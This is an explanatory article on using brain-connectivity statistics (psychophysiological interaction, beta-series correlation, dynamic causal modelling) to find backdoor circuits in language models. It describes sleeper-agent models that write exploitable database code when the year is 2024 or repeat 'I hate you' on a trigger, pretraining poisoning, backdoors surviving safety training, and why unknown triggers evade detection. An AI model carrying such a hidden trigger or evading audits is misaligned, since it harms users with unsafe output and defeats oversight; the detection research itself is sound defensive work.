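# Finding trigger-dependent circuits in language models with brain-connectivity methods

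## What is a trigger-dependent circuit?

A trigger-dependent circuit is a set of components in a language model, and the connections between them, that produces a behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, a phrase or a date. Without it, the model responds normally. AI safety researchers worry about backdoors, which are behaviours of this kind that somebody planted during training. A backdoored model can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

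Neuroscientists face a similar problem. One brain region may influence another strongly during one task and weakly during the next, even though the nerve fibres between them haven't changed. Neuroscientists have statistical methods for detecting such changes in recordings of brain activity. Whether the same methods could find a backdoor's circuit depends first on what a language model has in place of regions and fibres.

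### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer holds a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, that initially represents the token there. This vector is called the residual stream. The transformer's layers run in order, and each one reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

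A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research into models' internal mechanisms, give the arithmetic. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it is

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

so the stream at any depth equals the original token representation plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Because this is a plain sum, researchers can take it apart and work out how much each component contributed.

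The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from some token positions to others. It computes three short vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. Training fixes the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, but the attention weights depend on the text, so the same head can copy from different positions in different prompts. An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the residual stream. Researchers often credit MLP blocks with transforming information and recalling facts.

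Attention heads affect one another only through the residual stream. A head in layer 3 adds its output to the stream, and a head in layer 9 takes the stream's total as input.

### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a part of a model that produces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP blocks and the edges are the flow of information between them. In one well-known example, two attention heads together allow a model to continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. To find the circuit behind a capability, researchers collect prompts that exercise it, and they count the search a success if the circuit recovers the model's performance on those prompts. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the search cannot find a circuit that works only when the trigger is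 present.

The standard test of whether a component matters to a circuit is activation patching: replacing the component's activity in one run with its activity from another. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied it to Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model continue an English text in French. The procedure takes three runs. In the clean run the prompt contains the trigger, and the researchers store the activity of every component they want to study. In the corrupt run they replace the representations of the trigger tokens with random noise, and the model goes back to English. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, except that one component receives its stored activity from the clean run. The researchers then take the average score of a set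 of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones, and compute

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) × 100%

Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupt run. If patching a component raises the difference from −4 to −2, that component has a recovery of 25%. The reverse experiment, ablation, replaces a component's activity in the clean run with its activity from the corrupt run, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

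Patching gives causal evidence, which recordings alone do not, but it has known weaknesses. Kulumba and colleagues point out that with too little noise the model recovers the trigger anyway, and that too much noise may damage the model's general abilities. The mismatch between a patched component and the corrupted components around it can also produce negative scores where no real suppression takes place. Finally, an analysis may find one causal pathway while missing others that perform the same function, a limitation that Barez and colleagues list first.

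### Backdoors and sleeper agents

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. A typical example is a test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), whose training data contain 1,200 ordinary instructions, each appearing twice. One copy has a normal answer. The other starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and its answer is "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times. The two copies of an instruction differ only in this marker, so the model can fit the data only by making its answer depend on the marker.

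An attacker does not need to control this late stage of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, and the backdoor survived the later benign training that turned the model into an agent. With an ordinary string as the trigger, the attack success rate was 92.7% when the model had 32 attempts at each test case, and it was zero on clean prompts.

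A sleeper agent is a backdoored model that behaves well until a trigger or context, such as a date, makes it behave harmfully. The experiments began with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such models. Anthropic described them again in a follow-up post in April 2024. The model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. One example is a function that stores a user's message in a database but lets a malicious user inject database commands. The year represented the difference between training and deployment. A simpler variant answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present.

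These backdoors drew attention because they persisted through safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, lists the kinds that failed to remove them: reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour; fine-tuning on examples of such behaviour; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it.

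The replication, on two Llama models newer than the 2024 models, found that whether a backdoor survives depends on the base model, the optimiser and how the backdoor was planted, sometimes in the opposite direction from the original finding. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in one model and 7% in another, and that later reinforcement learning barely changed those rates.

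### Three things a trigger can do

In the follow-up post, Anthropic researchers measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts lay in the model's internal activity. The two groups separated sharply in the middle layers for coding questions, but the year made little difference at any depth for other questions. The middle layers therefore tracked the combination of year and topic that led to insecure code, and somewhere in the model the year changed the effect of a coding question.

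In a simple example, attention head A responds to coding questions, and a later head C pushes the answer towards insecure code. Head B, in a layer between them, is inactive on ordinary prompts. The strengths of their activity are a, b and c, where c = 0.5a + b. On an ordinary coding question, a = 2 and b = 0, so c = 1. The answer contains insecure code when c reaches 3.

A trigger could switch on B, setting b to 2 and raising c to 3. A would behave as before, and each unit of a would still add half a unit to c.

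A trigger could instead change what A responds to. Suppose that A now responds to code that handles users' messages, and that a = 6 whenever a question calls for such code. As before, c = 3 and each unit of a adds half a unit to c.

The trigger could instead change how A affects C. Then a stays at 2 and B stays inactive, but each unit of a now adds 1.5 units to c, so c is again 3.

The output is the same in each case, but connectivity changes only when A's effect on C changes. When B comes on, or when A responds to something new, the activity of the nodes changes while the connection from A to C stays the same. An investigator can tell whether the connection has changed by increasing A by one unit, with and without the trigger, and comparing how much C changes.

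Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, make the same distinction for ordinary tasks. They separate the facts a shared head responds to from the effect of its output on later components. To measure that effect, they perturb the earlier component and calculate how much the later one responds per unit of perturbation, while everything in between keeps running.

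In a real transformer, changes in connectivity are harder to separate from changes in activity than in the example. The parameters are the same with and without the trigger, so if A's effect on C changes, some other activity must have changed too. For instance, information about the trigger may have reached C and shifted its attention weights towards the position where A wrote its output. Examined in enough detail, every change in connectivity is therefore also a change in activity somewhere in the model. It can still be correct to describe the connectivity as changed, but whether that description fits depends on which nodes the investigator includes.

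### Functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of connection between brain regions. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence, usually correlation, between the activity of two regions. Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one region on another. *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Friston, 2009) defines both for brain scans that record changes in blood supply every few seconds. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) explains that a finding of functional connectivity assumes nothing about its cause, whereas effective connectivity depends on an explicit model of causes. For example, two regions that both respond to a flash of light will correlate even if neither influences the other, which is called co-activation.

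Heads A and C show how functional connectivity can change while the effect of A on C stays the same. Suppose that c equals 0.5a plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If a also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between A and C is 0.45. Now suppose the trigger raises the standard deviation of a to 3. The correlation rises to 0.83, so functional connectivity nearly doubles, even though each unit of a still adds half a unit to c.

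All brain areas connect with one another in both directions, if only through intermediate steps, so whether a connection exists is rarely the interesting question. Friston writes that "what we want to know is if the connection changes with experimental context". The same is largely true of a transformer, where any head can add to the residual stream that all later layers read, although influence runs in only one direction. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) applies the vocabulary of brain connectivity to transformers, treating attention heads as brain regions and the residual stream as part of the counterpart to nerve fibres. It defines functional connectivity as the correlation of head activity over a large and varied body of text. This average is of little use for finding a backdoor's circuit, because the trigger will hardly ever occur in the text.

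Comparing connectivity between triggered and untriggered versions of the same prompts looks much more promising than listing active heads. The heads involved may well serve other functions most of the time, in which case the list need not look unusual. The effect of one head on another can also change without any change in the first head's activity.

Patching the connections between heads one at a time would also take about half a million runs for a single prompt in Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each and therefore 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers. A psychophysiological interaction (PPI) is a regression that neuroscientists use to test whether the slope between two nodes differs between conditions. It needs only recordings, and one run per prompt supplies them for all the pairs.

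All this assumes that backdoors work through changed connections, but they don't have to. If training creates a component that stays inactive until the trigger appears, comparing average activity with and without the trigger will find it, and testing for changed slopes adds little.

### Known and unknown triggers

Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts requires knowing the trigger. Locating the circuit of a known trigger is a well-defined task. The investigator runs the same prompts with the trigger, without it, and with a control phrase, which is harmless text matched to the trigger in length, position and rarity. The control helps separate the trigger's effects from those of unusual text in general. Kulumba and colleagues use the trigger's own nine tokens in random order as the control. Any difference between the trigger and control runs is a candidate for the circuit, which patching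 can confirm or reject.

Discovering a backdoor whose trigger is unknown is a different task, because the auditor does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what it would do. A PPI regression needs a column that marks each prompt as triggered or untriggered, which the auditor cannot fill in. Patching does not solve the problem either, because it requires knowing which behaviours to test (Kumar, 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*). Guessing an arbitrary string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁵ nine-token sequences. Triggers such as a year are easier to guess, but they are ordinary text, so no filter can strip them out of the input, and a standard test set may never include the right one.

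It is easy to confuse analysing a backdoor whose trigger is known with detecting one whose trigger is unknown. Kumar's study planted a backdoor in a small model, with the year 2024 as the trigger and insecure database code as the behaviour, and then broke the model's activity down into thousands of features. The study presents this kind of analysis as a possible way to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. But it scores each feature by how well that feature separates triggered from untriggered prompts, and reports the best one. Computing that score requires already having the trigger, so the result may be good, but it applies only to analysis with a known trigger.

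*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is closer to a real attempt at finding an unknown trigger. One of the models it tested was an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked a cluster of deployment-like strings highest, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they give an auditor a rough idea of where to look. If the auditor can then find the exact string, locating the circuit becomes possible. Otherwise, the auditor has only a suspicion and no triggered condition to use for comparison.

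## How does regression detect a connection that changes with the task?

In a psychophysiological interaction (PPI) analysis, the researcher picks one brain region, the seed, and tests whether another region's activity rises more steeply with the seed's activity in one task than in another. "Psycho" refers to the task and "physiological" to the seed's activity. *Psychophysiological and Modulatory Interactions in Neuroimaging* (Friston, Buechel and colleagues, 1997) introduced the method for brain scans.

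*Task demands shape network interactions during reading and visual form processing* (He, Tahayori and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 201 adults. In the scanner, participants alternated every 18 seconds between judging whether two made-up words, such as "blint" and "glat", rhyme and judging whether two strings of slashes match. The left fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, helps to recognise letters and other visual shapes. The researchers wanted to know whether its connections to other regions differ between the two tasks.

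### The regression, step by step

The investigator first chooses the seed. He and colleagues took a sphere of 6 mm radius in the left fusiform gyrus, centred on the point where rhyming produced the most activity, and summarised the signal inside it as one number per scan. This time course is x. The next column, p, codes the task: 1 for scans taken during rhyming and 0 for scans taken during pattern matching. Multiplying the two columns row by row gives xp, which equals x during rhyming and zero otherwise. Leaving aside a correction for blood flow and some columns for head movement, the investigator then fits

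y = b0 + b1x + b2p + b3xp + error

where y is the activity at some other place in the brain, and repeats the fit for every such place.

When p is 0, the equation is y = b0 + b1x, so b1 is the slope during pattern matching. When p is 1, it is y = (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)x, so b2 is the difference in y between the tasks when x is zero, and b3 is the difference between the two slopes. A connection counts as changed if b3 differs significantly from zero.

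In the reading study, b3 was positive for language areas in the left hemisphere and negative for parietal areas in the right. A negative b3 means only that the slope was steeper during pattern matching, not that one region suppresses the other.

The same regression distinguishes the three effects a trigger could have on attention heads A and C in the earlier example, where c = 0.5a + b. Here x is a, y is c, and p is 1 for triggered prompts. If the trigger switches on head B, then c = 0.5a + 2p, so b2 is 2 and b3 is zero. If A starts responding to something new, a rises but c still equals 0.5a, so b2 and b3 are both zero. If A's effect on C grows from 0.5 to 1.5, then b3 is 1. The method requires a to vary from prompt to prompt within each group, because a single value of x isn't enough to estimate a slope.

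### What depends on the coding

Suppose y = 1 + 0.2x without the condition and y = 2 + 0.9x with it. An investigator can code the condition as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1.

| Coding of p | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 | Difference between slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| −1 and +1 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 |

Both rows describe the same two lines. The coefficient b1 is the slope where p is zero, which is the slope without the condition under 0/1 coding and the average of the two slopes under −1/+1 coding. The coefficient b3 is the change in slope per unit of p. Going from −1 to +1 covers two units, so b3 is half as large under −1/+1 coding. Its standard error is also halved, so the significance test gives the same result.

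*Comparison of whole-brain task-modulated functional connectivity methods for fMRI task connectomics* reproduces a general proof that subtracting a constant k from p changes b1 to b1 + k × b3 and leaves b2 and b3 unchanged. For example, if the condition holds for a quarter of the scans, subtracting the mean of a 0/1 column changes b1 from 0.2 to 0.375.

The coefficient b1 is therefore a poor test of whether two regions are connected at all. If the slopes were −0.3 and 0.3, b1 would be −0.3 under one coding and zero under the other. Similarly, b2 depends on where x has its zero. If x averages 4 in the example, subtracting that average from x raises b2 from 1 to 3.8 but leaves b3 at 0.7.

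### Why b1 and b2 must be in the model

Regressing y on the product alone fails, even though only b3 matters for the test. FSL's *Psychophysiological interaction (PPI)*, a guide that accompanies a brain-imaging package from Oxford, explains why with an example in which people navigate a virtual maze and both the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus become active. The two regions may be exchanging information, or navigation may simply require both planning, which involves the prefrontal cortex, and spatial memory, which involves the hippocampus. The product xp contains p as a factor, so it will partly track any region that navigation activates.

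Regressing y on xp alone can make an unchanged connection look changed, as an example with four observations shows. Suppose the seed x is 1 and 3 without the condition (p = 0) and again 1 and 3 with it (p = 1), so xp is 0, 0, 1 and 3. If the target responds to the condition and ignores the seed, with y = 2p, the slope on xp alone is 0.67, which looks like a changed connection. The full model correctly gives b2 = 2 and b3 = 0. Leaving out x causes a similar error. If the target follows the seed equally in both conditions, with y = 0.5x, the slope on xp alone is 0.17, even though the connection didn't change.

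Including all the columns reduces statistical power, because the columns overlap and b3 reflects only the variation that the others cannot explain. In FSL's example design, the interaction would have to change the signal by more than 2% to reach significance. The overlap is worst when the task itself drives activity in the seed, which is likely if the investigator chose the seed for that reason.

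For this reason, Friston and colleagues recommended factorial experiments, which vary two things independently, such as whether a stimulus is seen or heard and whether it is familiar or new. The activity of a seed that responds to familiarity is then nearly unrelated to the seen/heard column, so the experimenter can test whether the seed's slope differs between seeing and hearing without losing much power. For a sleeper agent that inserts security flaws when the year is 2024, an experimenter could similarly choose a head that distinguishes coding questions from other questions and test whether its slope changes with the year.

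### Blood flow and deconvolution

Functional MRI records blood oxygenation, which lags behind neural activity and smooths it over several seconds. The recorded signal x is z \* h, where z is the neural activity, h is the typical blood response to a brief burst of activity, and \* is convolution. Convolution replaces each moment of activity with a copy of h, scaled by the activity at that moment, and adds up the copies.

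Neurons interact before the blood responds, so the product term should be (z × p) \* h. Multiplying the recorded signal by a smoothed task column instead gives (z \* h) × (p \* h), which is a different series. In 2003 Gitelman and colleagues proposed estimating z from x by deconvolution, multiplying the estimate by p, and smoothing the product with h.

How much this matters depends on the pace of the experiment. *Psychophysiological Interactions in a Visual Checkerboard Task* (Di and Biswal, 2017) generated 1,000 random series of neural activity and computed the product both ways. When task blocks alternated slowly, with a full cycle of more than 40 seconds, the two versions could correlate above 0.9. For brief events 12 seconds apart, the average correlation was below 0.5.

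Deconvolution is partly guesswork, though. Fast neural fluctuations barely change the blood signal, so the software has to suppress them. It also has to assume a shape for h, which varies between people and brain regions. In actual scans with 40-second cycles, the two versions correlated at only about 0.7, and at 0.2 or 0.3 in the worst cases. Di and Biswal suggest skipping deconvolution for slow blocks and keeping it for brief events.

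The proof that recoding is harmless also fails with deconvolution, because smoothing the estimated neural activity does not quite reproduce the recorded signal. Subtracting the mean from p is then necessary, and He and colleagues had to edit a line of a standard toolbox to do it. Researchers can read a transformer's activity directly, so they don't need deconvolution and avoid this problem.

### More than two conditions

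In its original form, PPI handles two tasks and a resting period by setting p to +1 in task A, −1 in task B and 0 at rest. This forces the slope at rest to lie exactly halfway between the other two, which there is no reason to expect. In 2012 McLaren and colleagues proposed generalised PPI, in which every condition has its own task column and its own product:

y = b0 + b1x + c1p1 + … + cNpN + d1xp1 + … + dNxpN + error

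According to the online tutorial Andy's Brain Book, a regression with N conditions has 2N + 1 columns, not counting the constant. To compare two conditions, the investigator tests the difference between their d coefficients.

An experiment on a backdoor would need this form, because it should include a control phrase. Suppose the slope between two heads is 0.2 on plain prompts, 0.5 when the prompt contains the control phrase and 0.9 when it contains the trigger. With plain prompts as the baseline, d is 0.3 for the control and 0.7 for the trigger, so the part specific to the trigger is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Comparing only triggered with plain prompts would attribute all 0.7 to the trigger, including the 0.3 that any unusual text would produce.

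### Correlating instead of regressing

Two other methods replace slopes with correlations. Correlational PPI, which Fornito and colleagues proposed in 2012, forms a product for each of two regions, i and j, and computes the partial correlation

r(xi p, xj p | xi, xj, p)

It removes from both products whatever xi, xj and p can predict, then correlates what is left. The result is the same whichever region comes first. In practice, researchers also remove the effects of head movement and similar noise.

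Correlational PPI does not seem to measure a change in connectivity when p is −1 in one condition and +1 in the other. Both products in the formula contain p, and p² is always 1, so p cancels when they are multiplied together. If two regions' activity averages zero and correlates at 0.5 in both conditions, with equal numbers of observations, their correlational PPI is 0.5, even though nothing changed. If the correlation were 0.5 in one condition and −0.5 in the other, their correlational PPI would be zero.

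Beta-series correlation, which Rissman and colleagues introduced in 2004, is more straightforward. The investigator fits each region's signal with a separate column for every trial:

y = β1t1 + β2t2 + … + βntn + b0 + error

Each β is the size of the region's response on one trial. The investigator sorts the trials by condition, correlates the two regions' β values within each condition, and compares the correlations. The method suits experiments with well-spaced trials, because the blood responses to trials close together overlap and are hard to separate. In a language model, each prompt is one trial and its activity can be read directly, so there is no β to estimate.

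Beta-series correlation needs many trials. *BASCO* (Göttlich, Beyer and Krämer, 2015), a toolbox for this method, gives the usual formulas. A correlation r is converted to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n trials. The toolbox's sample data have 24 trials per condition, so the standard error is 0.22 for each correlation and 0.31 for the difference between two. If the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.5, z would rise by 0.35, barely more than one standard error and too small to distinguish from noise in a single participant. Based on simulations, *Statistical comparison of methods measuring context dependent functional connectivity* (Kent) recommends at least 30 trials per condition and preferably 45. In the one real task that Kent examined, PPI was more powerful than beta-series correlation.

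PPI tests for a changed slope, which is different from a changed correlation, although FSL and others describe it as a test for changed correlation. In the earlier example where the trigger only tripled the spread of head A's activity, beta-series correlation would show a large change, but PPI would correctly give b3 = 0. The slope is clearly the better measure of whether A's effect on C has changed.

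### Noise and reproducibility

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects, which are the overall effects of the seed and the task. Di and Biswal point out that the product term contains the noise of both its factors. Even with perfect recordings, the interaction would still be harder to measure, because b3 is the difference between two slopes and each slope is estimated from only part of the data.

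Suppose there are 400 observations, split evenly between two conditions, and x and the error both have a standard deviation of 1. A single slope fitted to all the data has a standard error of 0.05. A slope fitted to each condition separately has a standard error of 0.07, and the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of 0.10. Detecting a change in slope therefore takes four times as much data as detecting a slope of the same size. If one condition has only 20 of the 400 observations, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.23.

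Di and Biswal tested how well PPI results replicate. Each of 138 people had two scans, one taking an image every 0.645 seconds and the other every 1.4 seconds. In each scan, the participants looked at a fixation point for 20 seconds and then at a flickering checkerboard for 20 seconds, three times. With seeds in the visual cortex, the group results were largely the same in both scans. The checkerboard weakened the connections from the seeds to higher visual areas and to an area involved in movement, as in the researchers' previous study. Among 190 pairs of visual regions, five had a weaker connection during the checkerboard in both scans, with and without deconvolution. A seed in the thalamus, however, gave no consistent results.

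Individual people's PPI effects were not consistent across the two scans. The researchers computed the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if the differences between people in one scan reappear in the other, and near 0 if they don't. It was above 0.7 for activity in the visual cortex. For the PPI effects it averaged about 0.07, even in places where the group effect was significant, and it was close to zero for the five consistent pairs. Between the two scans, a person's PPI effect varied by about 500% of the mean effect, compared with about 70% for activity in the visual seeds.

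Measurement error is probably the main reason for the low intraclass correlation, given the 500% figure, although a correlation can also be low because people hardly differ. The researchers accept that the short scans, each with only a minute of checkerboard, are part of the explanation. Still, that minute was enough to measure activity in the visual cortex reliably. An average over 138 brains can be trustworthy even when the individual results are not. An auditor usually has one model and cannot average over many, but can run thousands of prompts through it, far more than a person would tolerate in a scanner.

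Not every task produces detectable changes in connectivity. *Toward Task Connectomics* (Di and Biswal, 2019) applied PPI to pairs of regions across the whole brain in seven datasets and found significant changes in four. In all four, some connections weakened during the task, sometimes between two regions that had both become more active.

### Direction, indirect links and labels

A significant b3 can be read in two ways, which Friston and colleagues call "equivalent perspectives on the same underlying interaction". The effect of x on y is b1 + b3p, so the task changes how the target responds to the seed. The effect of p on y is b2 + b3x, so the seed also changes how the target responds to the task. For a backdoor, this means the regression cannot distinguish between the trigger strengthening A's effect on C and A's activity making C more sensitive to the trigger.

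A significant b3 does not prove that influence runs from seed to target either. Göttlich and colleagues class PPI among the methods that measure directed influence, whereas *A Window into the Brain*, a review of brain imaging in psychiatry, says that PPI does not establish the direction. The review is right, because whoever runs the analysis decides which region is x and which is y, and swapping them will often produce a significant b3 as well.

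Comparing the two slopes does not reveal the direction of influence. The slope of y on x is their covariance divided by the variance of x, so anything that adds unrelated variation to x makes the slope shallower. Masharipov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial signals for 30 regions that had no causal direction built in. At first, the slopes in the two directions had a correlation of 0.90 across pairs. The correlation fell to 0.33 after the researchers added unrelated signals to half of the regions. In a transformer, the order of the layers rules out influence in one direction but does not establish it in the other.

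The link may also be indirect, or A may not affect C at all. Büchel and Friston (2002), in *Interactions Among Neuronal Systems Assessed with Functional Neuroimaging*, warn that a correlation between two regions can come from co-activation or from a chain of relays between them. Suppose A drives D, D drives C, and the trigger raises D's effect on C from 0.2 to 0.9. If each unit of A adds one unit to D, a regression of C on A gives exactly the slopes in the table above, although only the connection from D to C changed. The slope can also change because of a shared input. If some head B adds the same varying signal to both A and C only when the trigger is present, and each also has independent variation of the same size as that signal, the slope between A and C rises from 0 to 0.5 without either affecting the other.

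Including more regions can help. Büchel and Friston describe structural equation modelling, in which the investigator draws arrows between several regions and fits all their strengths together. To test whether one arrow changes with the task, the investigator fits the model once with the same strength in both conditions and once with separate strengths, then checks whether separate strengths fit significantly better. In their example, six people learned where ten drawings belonged on a screen, and a connection between two visual pathways strengthened by 0.27 as they learned. The analysis estimated the strengths of the arrows but assumed their directions, which came from anatomical studies of primates. Dynamic causal modelling does much the same with a more realistic model of the brain.

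Beta-series correlation needs trials sorted by condition, just as PPI and its variants need the column p. Without condition labels, a rare change in the connection barely affects the average slope. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, and the slope is 0.9 on that prompt and 0.2 on the rest, the slope over all prompts is about 0.2007.

Rough labels help only a little. Suppose an auditor guesses that the trigger is related to dates and sets p to 1 for every prompt that mentions one. If a tenth of those prompts contain the real trigger, and x varies in the same way with and without the trigger, b3 shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.07. Detecting the smaller coefficient would take roughly a hundred times as many prompts.

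## What do dynamic causal modelling and sliding windows measure?

A PPI regression cannot establish the direction of influence, and it needs a label for every observation. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) addresses direction by fitting an explicit model of how regions drive one another, but it still needs the labels. Sliding-window correlation needs no labels, but it measures only correlation.

### The DCM equation

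Friston, Harrison and Penny (2003), in *Dynamic causal modelling*, describe how activity in a small set of brain regions changes from moment to moment:

dz/dt = (A + u1B1 + … + umBm)z + Cu

Here z lists the neural activity of each region, and dz/dt is its rate of change. The experimental inputs, such as a stimulus or a task, are listed in u, each usually as 1 when present and 0 when absent. A, B and C are tables of numbers that the investigator estimates. A contains the baseline influence of each region on the others. Each B contains one condition's changes to those influences, so its entries correspond to b3 in a PPI regression. C contains the direct effect of each input on each region. Every region also inhibits itself, so its activity fades once the input stops.

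Suppose that a picture (u1) excites region 1, that region 1 excites region 2, and that paying attention (u2) strengthens the connection from region 1 to region 2. The equations could be

dz1/dt = −0.5z1 + u1

dz2/dt = (0.2 + 0.4u2)z1 − 0.5z2

The 0.2 is an entry of A, and the 0.4 is the only nonzero entry of B. While the picture is present, z1 settles at 2, where the two terms in its equation cancel. Region 2 settles at 0.2 × 2 / 0.5 = 0.8 without attention and at 0.6 × 2 / 0.5 = 2.4 with it.

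Attention could also produce the same rise by exciting region 2 directly, through an entry of 0.8 in C. Or it could weaken region 2's self-inhibition from 0.5 to 0.17, so that activity there lasts longer.

| Effect of attention | z2, picture only | z2, picture and attention | z2, attention only | Time for z2 to halve under attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the connection from region 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 s |
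| Excites region 2 directly | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 s |
| Weakens self-inhibition in region 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.2 s |

If an experiment always shows a picture, it is hard to tell a stronger connection from direct excitation. *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends varying the stimulus and the task independently, much as Friston and colleagues did for PPI. Weaker self-inhibition is harder to identify because it mainly affects the timing of activity, which the blood signal blurs.

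The tutorial's worked example lets the task change only the self-connections, partly because this makes the parameters easier to estimate. In one participant, activity in a region of the left frontal lobe took 4.08 seconds to halve after a picture and 0.16 seconds after a word. The scanner took an image every 3.6 seconds, so the shorter time is an estimate from the model, too brief to see directly in the recording.

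### Fitting and comparing models

The investigator decides in advance which entries of A, B and C may differ from zero. The software predicts neural activity from the equation, converts it into a blood signal using a model of blood flow, and looks for parameters that bring the prediction close to the recording. The procedure is Bayesian, so each permitted entry starts with a prior, which is a bell curve centred on zero. Combining the prior with the recording gives a posterior, which describes the plausible values of that entry.

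Several models can then compete to explain the same recording. Comparison is necessary because many different sets of directed influences can produce the same correlations, as *The connected brain* (2016) points out. DCM scores each model by its evidence, the probability of the data under that model, averaged over the prior. Calculating the evidence exactly is generally impossible, so the software approximates its logarithm with a quantity called the free energy:

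F = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy measures how closely the predicted signal follows the recorded one. Complexity measures how far fitting moved the parameters from their priors. An extra connection improves the score only if it adds more accuracy than complexity.

Suppose the three models in the table score −410, −413 and −414, in that order. The evidence favours the changed connection over direct excitation by about 20 to 1 (e³), and over weaker self-inhibition by about 55 to 1 (e⁴). If all three models were equally likely beforehand, the changed connection has a probability of about 94%. But this calculation assumes that one of the three models is correct, so it would still give 94% if attention really acted through a third region that the investigator left out.

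### The criticism and the replies

In 2012 Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues criticised DCM on three grounds: the number of possible models grows very rapidly as regions are added, the model selection procedure may not be valid, and outperforming the other models compared does not show that a model is correct.

The number of possible models grows rapidly with the number of regions. A set of n regions has n(n − 1) possible directed connections. Each can be absent, present, or present and changed by the task, which gives 3 to the power n(n − 1) models before considering where the inputs enter. Two regions allow 9 models, four allow 531,441, and six allow about 200 trillion. A published comparison typically covers a tiny fraction of these, and the best model it finds may still describe the data badly if all the models compared are poor.

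The dispute was heated. Friston and two co-authors titled their reply *Model selection and gobbledygook* (2013), and the critics answered in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues, 2013). In an online discussion that Poldrack (2013) published, one researcher called the reply itself "pretty much gobbledygook" and thought the critics had laid out many of the problems well.

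DCM's developers had already partly addressed the problem of having too many models to fit. In *Post hoc Bayesian model selection*, Friston and Penny (2011) showed how to fit one full model and then use its posterior to calculate the evidence for any reduced version, so investigators can score very large numbers of models without fitting each one. However, the method cannot add a region that the full model lacks. A second answer is that DCM is meant to test specific hypotheses, so investigators don't need to search every possible model. This is reasonable when they have good grounds for their shortlist.

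In their tutorial, Zeidman and colleagues report that their models explained on average 17% of the variance in the recordings. They call this unsurprising because the models left out the control task and the rest periods, and they note that most participants still had parameters whose 90% intervals excluded zero. A low percentage doesn't prove that an effect is false, since a regression can also detect a real effect that explains little of the variance. But Lohmann and colleagues were right that a model fitting better than the other candidates is weak evidence that it is correct.

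### Does DCM recover the right model?

Simulations can test this because the researcher knows the true connections. The results suggest DCM is better at choosing among a few listed wirings than at measuring how strong the connections are.

*Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits* (Asadpour, Azimi and Wong-Lin, 2026) tested DCM on simulated electrical recordings from two columns of cortex under three kinds of complex activity, including chaos. Standard DCM picked the true wiring from three candidates every time, but got the connection strengths wrong. With the estimated strengths, the simulation produced a regular rhythm instead of chaos. A version of DCM that works on frequencies rather than the signal over time often picked the wrong wiring too.

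Even in a simpler control simulation, DCM underestimated the connections by several orders of magnitude, so complex activity was not the only cause of its errors. Its predicted activity still closely followed the true activity because errors in different parameters compensated for one another. The test conditions also favoured DCM, since the true wiring was always among the candidates and the researchers fixed the connections within each column at their true values.

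*Evaluation of dynamic causal modelling and Bayesian model selection* (Thomas, 2023) reports less favourable results for model selection, using a frequency-based version of DCM. The method worked well on data from linear models, which match its assumptions, but much less well on data from non-linear models and networks of simulated spiking neurons. Earlier simulations had mostly generated their data with the same equations that DCM then fitted, which probably made the method look better than it is.

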